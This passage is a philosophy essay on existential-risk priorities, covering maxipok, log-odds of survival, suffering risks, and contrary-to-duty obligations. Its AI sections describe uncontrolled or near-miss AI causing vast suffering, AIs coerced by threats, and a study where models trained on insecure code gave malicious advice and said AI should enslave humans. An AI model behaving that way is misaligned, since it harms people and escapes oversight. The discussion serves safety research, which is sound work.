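Under maxipok, all that matters is whether an outcome is OK, so a barely acceptable future counts the same as a wonderful one. Even if the future is vast, this requires the further assumption that there are hardly any barely acceptable futures. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones.

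MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. In their precise version, futures cluster around a very high value and a value near zero, with little in between, and no action can move an outcome out of the two clusters. They also divide the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, and treat the value after a catastrophe as zero. An action that changes P from P₁ to P₂ and K from K₁ to K₂ then has this benefit:

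benefit = (P₂ − P₁) × K₁ + P₂ × (K₂ − K₁)

The first term is the action's existential impact, the value of making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the value of improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens.

Suppose that the best possible future is worth 100, and that humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. One project would raise that chance to 81 percent. Another would leave it unchanged but close a tenth of the gap in value between the average surviving future and the best one. The average surviving future might be worth 99 if Dichotomy is true, or 50 if surviving futures vary widely in value.

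| Project | Average surviving future worth 99 | Average surviving future worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance from 80% to 81% | 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.50 |
| Close a tenth of the gap to the best future | 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.80 × 5 = 4.00 |

With Dichotomy, lowering the risk is worth about twelve times as much as the partial improvement, but without it, only an eighth as much. The people who benefit count equally in both cases. The partial improvement is worth little with Dichotomy only because there is almost nothing left to improve.

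### The case against two kinds of future

MacAskill and Assadi accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the long-term future matters most, but they argue that maxipok can still lead people badly wrong. In their example, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as it lasts. Someone following maxipok would accept the government. But if a future without it is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, while accepting it gives 95. Accepting would be better only if the government removed a risk above 5 percent.

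If Dichotomy were true, such a case could hardly arise, because no surviving future would be 5 percent worse than another. MacAskill and Assadi therefore examine three reasons for believing Dichotomy.

One argument for this view is that any society good enough to survive may gradually become almost as good as possible. But survival doesn't seem to guarantee moral improvement. In one thought experiment, a single immortal dictator controls the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind. People with enormous wealth might eventually spend most of it on their ideals instead of themselves, but those ideals could be mistaken.

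Another reason to expect only two clusters of futures is that goodness may have an upper limit that is easy to approach. A hundred billion happy and free people living at peace on a healthy Earth might be nearly as good as any future could be. MacAskill and Assadi find this intuitive but reply that badness has no matching lower limit, because a hellish world ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Futures in which humanity survives could then range from wonderful to far worse than extinction, instead of forming only two clusters.

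The third reason, which works the other way, is that the best use of resources might be so much better than the rest that any future without it is comparatively worthless. Some people do report experiences that were far better than their others. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 percent chance of ten neutral years. This suggests that they don't regard the best possible experience as a thousand times better than those moments. MacAskill and Assadi think the evidence is too weak to settle the matter.

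They add that different groups might divide up the future. If a group that uses resources in the best way controls 30 percent of them, the future has roughly 30 percent of the best possible value, and a small change in the group's share changes the total. This argument is most convincing if there are only a few groups. With thousands of groups, good and bad uses might average out to much the same total whatever anyone did today.

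They think uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives some weight to a theory with two clusters and some to a theory with a wide spread should expect a fair chance of something in between. This would not hold if the best futures were also far better on the two-cluster theory than on the other, because they would then dominate the average. They do not think anyone can rely on this exception, because it depends on a disputed way of comparing value between moral theories.

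### Better and worse kinds of lock-in

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still think that only extinction has lasting effects. Empires fall and laws change, so perhaps the effects of everything else will fade over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi disagree, because they think that values, institutions and the distribution of power may become effectively permanent within this century, which they call "lock-in". Until lock-in happens, its bad effects are still avoidable in the sense used here, and much of their argument is that people can influence what becomes permanent.

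They describe two ways it could happen. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities that match or exceed people's, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, such a system could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and check them against the original to see whether its goals had changed. The second is space settlement. If attacking a distant star system is much harder than defending it, whoever arrives first may keep it forever. Earlier events could matter too, because a dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and have AGI before those run out.

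Some permanent arrangements could be much better than others. The first AGI systems could have better or worse goals, a world government could share power or concentrate it, and the law could protect digital minds or ignore them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest postponing irreversible decisions, requiring states to renew major treaties periodically, and preventing any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. If some lock-in is unavoidable, these measures limit how much goes wrong, much like opening the channel above the valley.

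They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. They don't calculate this, and someone who thinks that even an AI-run state would eventually break down could reasonably put the chance much lower. But losses short of extinction can matter even if they aren't very likely. The forum post *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* uses a model in which a lesser catastrophe can permanently reduce the total number of present and future lives, for instance by a quarter. The expected loss from a 4 percent chance of such a catastrophe is the same as from a 1 percent chance of extinction.

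MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing maxipok with work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, adds that this does not make reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms. They object to treating it as the only priority.

Defenders of maxipok can reply that a bad enough lock-in already counts as an existential catastrophe, because the loss of potential is permanent and drastic. If most lasting mistakes would leave the future worth less than a tenth of what it could have been, following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent most of them. Maxipok is also a rule of thumb, so a few exceptions, such as the world government, need not refute it. And it is easier to agree on, because rival states that could never settle which values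 should last might still agree not to destroy the world.

This reply works well for the dictator but less well for moderate losses. If a catastrophe is any future worth less than 10 percent of the best, falling from 11 to 9 percent is a catastrophe, but rising from 11 to 60 percent doesn't matter, because 11 and 60 percent are both OK outcomes. Defenders could raise the cutoff so that losing half the possible value also counts as drastic. But the higher they put it, the less maxipok differs from the advice to make the future as good as possible. So the dispute depends largely on whether lasting mistakes usually destroy nearly all of the future's value or often destroy a moderate share of it. Nobody has good evidence about that, which is a reason not to ignore moderate losses.

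### Measuring effort by the log-odds of survival

The principle of maximising the chance of survival can be discouraging when that chance looks tiny. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that humanity was almost certain to build AI that would kill everyone. Even doubling the chance of survival, he said, would take it only "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", and defined dignity as the log-odds of survival. He published the essay on April Fools' Day, but Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reports hearing him say basically the same things on other days.

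The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* uses base 10, whereas Yudkowsky used bits, or base 2, so that each doubling of the odds adds one bit. The choice of base changes only the size of the unit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in log-odds | Gain in probability |
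|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 49 | 1.01 bits | 1 point |
| 50% to about 67% | 1 to 1 | about 2 to 1 | 1.01 bits | about 17 points |

Both changes multiply the odds by about 2.02, so they count equally on this scale, although the second adds 17 times as much to the chance that people live.

Measuring progress in log-odds makes sense if progress has to accumulate. Suppose humanity will survive if its safety research reaches some unknown standard. If the uncertainty about that standard follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, equal improvements in the research add equal amounts to the log-odds of survival. When survival is very unlikely, an improvement barely changes its probability, but people have to make these early improvements to reach the point where further ones change it much more.

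Log-odds can also help people who disagree about the danger to agree about progress. Suppose a discovery triples the odds of survival. An optimist who thought humanity had a 75 percent chance would now put it at 90 percent, while a pessimist who put it at 1 percent would now put it at about 3 percent. They would disagree about whether the discovery added 15 percentage points or 2, but both could accept that it tripled the odds.

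Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage wishful thinking. People who can't bear bad odds often assume that something convenient is true, reasoning that everyone is doomed otherwise, and then work only on plans that depend on it. He thought it better to see the situation accurately, improve it slightly, and be ready if something turned out to be easier than expected.

Ladish agreed with almost all of this strategy but disliked its name. "Dying with dignity" reminded him of terminally ill patients accepting their deaths, and he found it demotivating. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Outs are the cards that could still turn the game around. A player who is far behind can't win by limiting losses, so a good one works out which cards are outs and plays for those, knowing that winning is unlikely but trying until the game is over.

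The advice to stop limiting losses suits a card game, where losing narrowly is no better than losing badly and players know which cards are in the deck. In the discussion under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one commenter warned that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, so a person who gambles on one may destroy others without noticing. Ladish granted that the danger was real but said he was more worried about people failing to look for good plans at all. He had already written in the essay that playing to your outs does not justify carrying out bad plans.

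### Where log-odds go wrong

Whether log-odds misdirect effort depends on how people use them. If humanity has one known chance of survival and a choice of projects with known results, log-odds and probability rank the projects in the same order, because whatever raises one raises the other. The rankings can diverge when the results are uncertain. Suppose a safe plan gives humanity a 10 percent chance of survival, while a riskier plan is equally likely to leave it with a 1 percent chance or a 30 percent chance. The riskier plan has a higher average probability of survival, but the safe plan has higher average log-odds.

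| Plan | Overall chance of survival | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | −3.17 bits |
| Risky | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5% | −3.93 bits |

Someone who maximises average log-odds will choose the safe plan and give up 5.5 percentage points of survival chance. The same person might even refuse free information. Suppose the risky plan is already under way and a test could reveal whether it has left a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance of survival. Before the test, the overall chance is 15.5 percent, or −2.45 bits in log-odds. The average log-odds after the test will be −3.93 bits, so taking the test appears to lose about one and a half bits, even though it doesn't change anyone's chance of surviving.

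Log-odds can also distort choices between different situations. A team might have to choose between two equally large colonies, raising the first's chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent or the second's from 50 to 60 percent. Choosing by log-odds would mean helping the first, a gain of 1.01 bits against 0.58, even though helping the second would add ten times as much probability of survival.

The best defence of log-odds is that they are a guide for the short run. A gambler who expects many more bets does well to think about multiplying their money, because going broke would end the game, even though they ultimately care about the amount. People whose chance of survival is very low may likewise do well to improve their odds while more opportunities are still to come, as long as they remember that the aim is to survive. This seems right, but it means that probability should decide whenever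 it conflicts with log-odds and no later opportunity depends on the choice.

Neither measure accounts for how bad a failure would be. Suppose that two projects each raise the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent, and that one of them would also spare people years of suffering in the other 98 percent of cases. Both projects score 1.01 bits, and they also rank equally under maxipok, because the outcome in those 98 percent of cases is not OK with either project.

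## The view that failures should be made less terrible

If humanity loses its future, everyone might die quickly, or vast numbers of people and other minds might suffer for centuries. Some writers, most of whom give priority to reducing suffering, think it is worth working to prevent that suffering even if this doesn't make survival more likely. Kahn distinguished between nuclear wars for much the same reason, but he was comparing wars that left survivors to rebuild, while these writers worry most about futures worse than extinction.

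Many people accept that some conditions are worse than death. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were mostly judging these conditions in advance, but some people who live with terrible illnesses choose euthanasia. Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilization could also meet a fate worse than extinction.

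They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. The definition also covers some futures that many people would call good. If humanity settled other galaxies and 1 percent of an immense population lived in misery, that would be an s-risk even if everyone else were happy.

### Gloor's fail-safe measures

The argument for planning around failure comes mainly from work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lukas Gloor made it in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), written at a research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. He began with how much has to go right for such an AI to bring about a very good future. The right people have to build it, and they have to know which values to give it, how to give it those values, and how to protect it from failures that are hard to foresee.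 If each of these four conditions had an independent 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only about 6 percent.

Gloor therefore asked which futures people should most want to avoid, and described three types of bad outcome:

- **Controlled AI gone bad.** The builders give the AI exactly the goals they intended, but the goals are bad. They might want to punish people they hate, or they might give every living person a galaxy with no rules about what happens there. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a related dilemma, in which an AI that does what its users want could still lead to catastrophe because people misuse it.
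- **Near misses.** The builders are careful but make a mistake. They might tell the AI to fill the universe with happy beings but describe happiness wrongly, so that it creates miserable ones.
- **Uncontrolled AI.** The AI has goals that nobody intended, which probably have nothing to do with sentient beings. Suffering would be a by-product, for instance if the AI ran worker programs that could feel pain, simulated the evolution of animals in detail, or fought other AIs.

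Nobody knows whether such programs could suffer. Gloor noted that evolution has produced many sentient minds, which he took as weak evidence that some of the easiest minds to build can suffer.

He called a measure "fail-safe" if it would reduce the suffering that follows a loss of control. One example is giving an AI system a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. Another is testing early AI systems only with goals that would do comparatively little harm if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent.

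Tobias Baumann later developed the idea in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. The term covers technical work to stop advanced AI from causing s-risks, whether or not control has failed. For example, suppose engineers have aligned an AI, so that it reliably pursues the values they intended. Changing its goals so that nobody gains by threatening it with suffering would be worst-case safety, but not a fail-safe measure, because nothing has failed.

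### Why avoiding the worst may be easier

Ruling out a few terrible outcomes is easier than achieving a very good one. An engineer who can't describe everything people value may still be able to prevent an AI from causing the worst outcomes.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky gives a further reason for optimism, although he doesn't write from a suffering-focused view. Most simple goals would lead a superintelligence to kill everyone, but few would lead it to keep people alive in torment. He argues that engineers can therefore stay well away from designs that would cause such torment. They can't stay as far from designs that would cause extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a few errors away from one that would destroy it.

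Baumann is more cautious. He thinks that avoiding the worst outcomes is probably somewhat easier than alignment, but that the hardest part may be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave. If so, engineers who could guarantee that an AI would avoid those outcomes would already have done most of the work of aligning it.

### What a fail-safe measure is worth

Suppose an AI project has a 20 percent chance of success, a 75 percent chance of an ordinary failure in which everyone dies quickly, and a 5 percent chance of a failure with vast suffering. A backup goal would leave the chance of success unchanged but turn some of the worst failures into ordinary ones.

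| | Success | Ordinary failure | Failure with vast suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the backup goal | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| With the backup goal | 20% | 77% | 3% |

Someone who counts only success might score it at 100 and both failures at 0. The expected score is then 0.20 × 100 = 20 with or without the backup goal, so the backup goal adds no value by this scoring.

Someone who counts only suffering might score the worst failure at −100 and the other outcomes at 0. The backup goal improves the expected score from −5 to −3.

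A person who counts both would get 20 − 5 = 15 without the backup goal and 20 − 3 = 17 with it. The gain is again 2, the same as if the chance of success rose from 20 to 22 percent and the chance of ordinary failure fell by 2 percentage points. Classical utilitarians could use scores like these, since they may think a vast number of miserable lives is as bad as the same number of happy lives is good. If the worst failure were ten times as bad, the gain would be 20, the same as from doubling the chance of success.

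Gloor thought that people with very different values could agree on fail-safe measures, because nearly all of them would find such measures good or at least acceptable. In the example, the person who counts only success has no reason to object to the backup goal, but also no reason to put resources into it. The same is true of anyone who follows Bostrom's maxipok rule. Sotala and Gloor point out that the rule covers futures full of suffering, but it doesn't distinguish them from extinction.

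Most people give some weight to suffering, so the agreement could be broad. It would weaken if the backup goal reduced the chance of success. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommend looking for measures that reduce either the risk of extinction or the risk of vast suffering without increasing the other.

### When a near miss is worse than a plain failure

Work that brings AI closer to human values could make the worst outcomes more likely. An AI with nearly the right values might create beings much like us but give them bad lives, which could be worse than if an AI with no connection to human values killed everyone and filled the universe with paperclips.

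An essay on near misses from the website Reducing Suffering describes this risk as a curve. The risk is close to zero with no alignment research, because nobody is trying to give AI human values, and zero with perfect research, because the attempt succeeds. It peaks somewhere in between, so whether more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak humanity is on.

The essay's extreme case is an error that reverses the AI's goal, so that it minimises what people value instead of maximising it. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering physically possible. An AI with the goal of minimising suffering could remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the reversed goal would create as much suffering as possible. On this admittedly simplistic calculation, giving an AI this goal does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above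 about one in a million.

People make similar errors in ordinary life. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the IT staff about a suspicious email sent to the campaign's chairman. A staff member replied that it was "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", but by then hackers had got into the chairman's account. An unintelligible reply would have done less harm.

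Some evidence also suggests that small changes in training can have broad effects on an AI. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, whose abstract appears on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. In as many as half of the cases tested, the models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for example by giving malicious advice or claiming that AI should enslave humans. In earlier experiments, this didn't happen if the user in the training examples wanted the insecure code for a computer security class. These results make it more plausible that a small mistake could have large effects, but they don't show that a nearly aligned AI would cause more suffering than one with unrelated goals.

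The essay doubts this too. An AI with roughly human values might at least avoid torture, while an AI with unrelated goals would have no reason to avoid it if simulating agony were useful. Even if near misses are worse, people needn't give up on alignment, because they could work on avoiding near misses instead.

Yudkowsky suggests one way engineers might make failures less terrible. If they give an AI a complete description of human values, V, one reversed sign gives them an AI that pursues −V. They could add a decoy, W, which ranks the appearance of a meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. An AI with its sign reversed would then fill the universe with paper instead of suffering. But an AI whose sign had not been reversed might notice that this event could only happen because W was part of its goal, and leave W out of any successor it built. Yudkowsky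 prefers to limit early AI systems to particular tasks and never give them a full description of human values. They would then lack the information to work out what people would find worse than death.

This advice also counts against some fail-safe measures. Sotala and Gloor warn that if an AI's backup goal were to reduce suffering, other AIs could coerce it by threatening to create suffering. A safer backup goal might not mention suffering at all.

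### Effort that could have gone into prevention

People who work on backup goals could have worked on making success more likely. In the example, someone who counts both success and suffering would value the backup goal as much as a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of success. If the same effort could have raised that chance by three points, that person should have spent it on success. Whether backup goals also make people less careful is a separate factual question.

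The case for this view depends heavily on how likely the worst failure is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. If the chance of the worst failure were 0.05 percent instead of 5 percent, eliminating it would gain only 0.05 on the scale used above, the same as raising the chance of success by a twentieth of a percentage point. For eliminating it to be worth a whole point, the worst failure would have to be twenty times as bad as success is good. People who give priority to suffering may well think it is at least that bad.

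Baumann replies that worst-case safety is very neglected, so the first people to work on it may find easy improvements. He also expects it to stay neglected. Companies have a commercial reason to build AI that does what its users want, but little reason to guard against s-risks. Neglect is a good argument for moving a few researchers into the field, but a weaker one for moving many.

### Whether anyone can predict the worst failures

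A fail-safe measure could do harm if its designers are wrong about which failures are worst. Gloor's report shows how difficult this is to judge. He argued that an AI that only wants to protect one paperclip might cause more suffering than one that wants as many as possible, although it sounds less dangerous. His reason was that protecting one paperclip takes few resources and leaves the rest free for simulations and other computations that might contain suffering minds. But he added in a footnote that such an AI might also be easier to compromise with. His argument may also count against his own proposal for an unambitious backup goal, which might leave resources free too.

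Baumann's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* (2017) lists more proposals, including tripwires that shut an AI down if it takes a tempting but forbidden opportunity. He concedes that many or all of them may be infeasible, since nobody knows what advanced AI will look like. A commenter on his introduction, evidently Gloor, called most of the 2016 ideas inapplicable and too "clumsy", and preferred research on bargaining and threats.

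The Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved in that direction. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it now studies how language models develop malicious personas and how AIs could bargain in ways that would leave every party better off. It also studies how its own work could backfire, because many intuitive measures have unintended consequences.

A more radical response is to stop trying to influence the distant future. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues develop the idea that people should set aside consequences they are clueless about, and argue that this favours helping people in the near term. Defenders of fail-safe measures can reply that people aren't clueless about everything. Few would doubt that an AI designed to torment people is worse than one that kills them quickly, and engineers can try to avoid building anything close to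 the first kind without ranking every other failure.

### Who bears the risk

In the calculations so far, a chance of happiness for some people could make up for a chance of misery for others. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, asks instead who bears a risk, whether they consented to it, who decides, and who benefits. He thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme suffering without their consent for someone else's "pure benefit", a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, driving a little too fast, which slightly endangers pedestrians, would be much easier to defend if you were taking a badly injured person to hospital than if you were trying to make someone's pleasure more intense.

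Suppose that another project would raise the chance of success from 20 to 24 percent, but also raise the chance of vast suffering from 5 to 6 percent. For someone who counts both equally, the expected score rises from 15 to 24 − 6 = 18, which is better than the backup goal achieves. But the project does badly on Knutsson's questions, because the people who suffer in the bad future would probably not be the people who would have been happy in the good one. Such different futures would contain different people, so the victims would have had no say and no chance of the benefit. Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create a wonderful future should generally be limited to those that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. The backup goal meets this condition, unlike the other project.

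However, not all of that project's benefits are pure. It lowers the overall chance of failure from 80 to 76 percent, and so makes it less likely that everyone alive today will die. Knutsson accepts that these deaths matter, and would treat them like deaths in any other mass disaster. But he doubts that the absence of future happy people is a disaster at all. Readers who disagree about that may think the project's larger benefits justify some additional risk.

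Requiring consent is also difficult when nobody can ask the people affected. Future people can't consent to being born, or to almost any policy with lasting effects. Knutsson thinks that larger benefits to other people can't make up for a lack of consent, though he doesn't treat that lack as an absolute bar. He also suggests that choosing not to create someone may not count as imposing a risk in the same way. His approach therefore favours a future with fewer people, which many who want to prevent extinction would reject.

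The same questions can count against reducing suffering. Suppose a measure made vast suffering less likely but increased the chance that everyone alive today would be killed. Those people would not have consented either, and most of them would gain nothing from it. Knutsson expects the main objection to s-risk work to be that the effort could do more good elsewhere, and that seems right for the backup goal. But a measure that put living people in greater danger would also have to be justified to them.

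## The duty to limit harm one should have prevented

The owner of the dam skipped a repair that would have kept the whole valley dry. It is too late to save all of it, but 600 homes are still dry, and he has the key to the channel gate. Most people would say that he must help to save those homes, and that his duty is stricter than anyone else's because his neglect put them in danger. He would have to wreck his own tractor if saving them required it, whereas a neighbour who lent one could reasonably refuse to have it wrecked.

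The person who should have prevented the harm comes first in the sense that he should bear the cost of limiting it, but nobody else should wait for him to act. If he has fled, the crew should break the lock, open the gate and charge him for the work.

The owner now has what philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies when a person has broken, or will break, another duty. Logicians have found this intuitive idea surprisingly hard to state without contradicting themselves.

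### Chisholm's neighbours

Roderick Chisholm was one of the first philosophers to address the problem, in 1963, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. His puzzle concerns deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. It has four statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
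3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These look consistent, and each seems to add something to the others. The third is the contrary-to-duty obligation, and it makes sense because neighbours who expect Jones may not look for help elsewhere.

The four statements, as written, are contradictory in standard deontic logic. Statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, since he does so in any world where everything is as it ought to be. Statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to tell them, and the standard system does not allow conflicting obligations.

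In statement 2, "ought" covers the whole conditional, while in statement 3 it covers only the second half. Rewriting one to match the other doesn't help much, because the rewritten statement then follows from the others and loses the information it had in English. If statement 3 becomes "it ought to be that if Jones doesn't go, he doesn't tell them," it follows from statement 1, because the conditional is true in any world where he goes. So does the opposite advice, that it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he *does* tell them. If statement 2 becomes "if he goes, he ought to tell them," it follows from the mere fact that he stays at home, since standard logic counts any conditional with a false first half as true.

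### Forrester's gentle murder

In 1984, James Forrester published a version with a more alarming conclusion:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering Jones.
6. If a person ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, the person ought to do the other thing too.
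7. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The conclusion contradicts the first line. Line 6 is a rule of standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) calls this rule normative inheritance.

One common solution is to reject the inference to line 4. On this account, "Smith ought to murder gently if he murders" ranks the options that remain once not murdering is set aside. Smith can leave Jones alone, murder him gently or murder him brutally. He ought to leave Jones alone, because that is the best of the three. Murdering gently is only the better of the two murders, and it doesn't become what Smith simply ought to do just because he will commit one of them. Pummer (2019) treats the case this way in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*.

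Other philosophers reject inheritance, and they have some independent reason to. A doctor ought to treat an injured cyclist, and treating one entails that there is an injured cyclist, but nobody ought to make sure that there is one. But people rely on inheritance all the time. If you ought to return a borrowed book and repay a debt, then presumably you ought to return the book. Anyone who rejects inheritance needs a weaker rule that keeps inferences like this.

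One can also read "ought" in line 2 as applying only to the manner of the murder. If Smith commits a murder, that murder ought to be gentle, but it doesn't follow that the murder ought to happen.

Some solutions instead assign the two duties to different times. The dam's owner ought to repair the wall before it gives way and open the channel afterwards. This works well for the dam but less well for Smith, who could still put down the knife until the moment he uses it. Until then, he has both the duty not to murder and the duty to murder gently if he murders at all.

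Smith can comply with lines 1 and 2 together by not murdering anyone. The puzzle arises only when a logician applies general rules to those lines. It would be a serious objection to contrary-to-duty obligations if obeying one forced a person to break the original duty.

The owner ought not to let the dam break, but if it does break, he ought to warn the valley that it has broken. The dam has broken, so he ought to give the warning. He can do so truthfully only if the dam has broken, so by Forrester's reasoning, it ought to have broken. Nobody would conclude that he needn't give the warning. People are much more certain that he should warn the valley than they are of any logical rule about "ought", so they have good reason to keep the duty and revise the rules.

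### Planning to fail

The owner's neglect is in the past, whereas people often plan for damage they could still prevent but expect not to. It is much less clear whether a person's future wrongdoing should affect what they ought to do now.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, a case that Holly Smith first described in 1978. A student asks the professor to review a paper before a job application.

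| What the professor does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Agrees and reviews the paper | First-rate job offer |
| Declines, so the student asks someone else | Second-rate job offer |
| Agrees but never reviews the paper | No job offer |

The professor could agree and then do the review. But if she agrees, she will put it off until it is too late, though nobody will force her to.

Actualists say she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) is a well-known defence of actualism.

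The main argument for actualism is that a possibilist duty can lead to the worst result. If the professor does as possibilists say and agrees, the student gets nothing. A friend who knew the professor well would surely tell her to decline. Possibilism also seems strange when only a person's own interests are at stake. Someone so afraid of flying that he will never board the plane would be foolish to buy a ticket, even though flying would be best for him.

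Possibilists can accept all this advice by appealing to a conditional obligation like Smith the murderer's. The professor ought to agree and review the paper, but given that she won't review it, she ought to decline. The friend's advice can be good without being true. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depended on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

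Actualism has the opposite problem, because it seems to let people off too easily. The less reliable the professor is, the less she has to do for her students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some versions, including Jackson and Pargetter's, give her duties she can't fulfil together. She ought to decline, since that is better than what would follow if she agreed. But she also ought to agree and review the paper, since doing both is better than declining. This is awkward, because Jackson and Pargetter themselves thought that any acceptable ethical theory must leave people able to fulfil all their duties. An actualist can reply that if she did agree and review the paper, agreeing would not have led to failure, so she would have had no duty to decline.

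Holly Smith later suggested that a later act is a real option only if the person could do it by wanting to now. If the professor will review the paper as long as she firmly resolves to today, reviewing it is a real option, and laziness is no excuse for declining. If no resolution she makes today would have any effect, she should choose among the options she can control.

The owner of the dam might have faced a similar choice a few years before the flood. Suppose he could start building a new wall, which would take two years, or dig the channel, which would take a month. A finished wall would reduce the expected harm to 20 homes, and the channel would reduce it to 40. But he has given up on every long project he ever began, and if he gave up on the wall halfway, he would have no money left for the channel and the expected harm would stay at 100 homes.

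An actualist who is sure he will give up on the wall would tell him to dig the channel, while a possibilist would tell him to build the wall. Both would agree that he ought to dig the channel if he isn't going to finish the wall.

In practice he would probably be unsure whether he will finish. *Probabilism* defends a third view, for agents whose future choices are still open. An owner who has only probabilities to go on can compare expected harms. If *p* is the chance that he finishes the wall, the expected harm of starting it is:

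20*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 80*p*

This is below the channel's 40 homes only if *p* is above 0.75. If *p* is 0.5, the expected harm from starting the wall is 60 homes, so he should dig the channel.

But *p* depends partly on him. If he could sign a contract today with a penalty large enough to raise his chance of finishing to 90 percent, starting the wall would reduce the expected harm to 28 homes. On Holly Smith's later account, he also couldn't ignore the contract just because he didn't want to sign it. Actualism also doesn't help someone whose failure is a decision he is making now, such as the man upstream who refuses to hold back his reservoir's water.

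The possibilist seems to have the better account of what an unreliable owner owes afterwards. The owner was right to dig the channel, given that he was going to abandon the wall. But if a flood destroys the 400 homes that the channel can't protect, he can hardly tell the families who lived there that he did everything he should have done. An actualist could criticise him for being unreliable, but would find it harder to say that he wronged the families by choosing the channel.

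A country that builds sea walls because other countries won't cut their emissions is planning around their failures rather than its own. It can't undo those failures by choosing better later, so both views let it take them into account.

### When saving some seems worse than saving none

People who might help without having caused the danger raise a different puzzle, which the philosopher Joe Horton published in 2017 as the "all or nothing problem". Edward, in *Farewell to arms?*, sets out Horton's example. A building is about to collapse on two children whom you don't know. You can do nothing, save one child or save both, but if you save either or both, the building will crush your arms. Two claims seem plausible:

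- You may do nothing, because losing your arms is a very large sacrifice.
- You may not save only one child, because you could save the other at no further cost.

Horton adds a principle he considers intuitively correct: if one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. Doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, so you ought to save neither child rather than only one. Someone who is willing to lose their arms for one child, but not for the other because they dislike that child, should apparently let both die.

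Harm limitation often involves similar choices. Suppose a volunteer can open the channel gate halfway, saving 300 homes, or fully, saving 600. Either would put her life at the same risk. She has a grudge against the people in the 300 homes that would be saved only if she opened it fully. If the argument is sound and she won't open the gate fully, she ought to stay at home and let all 600 flood.

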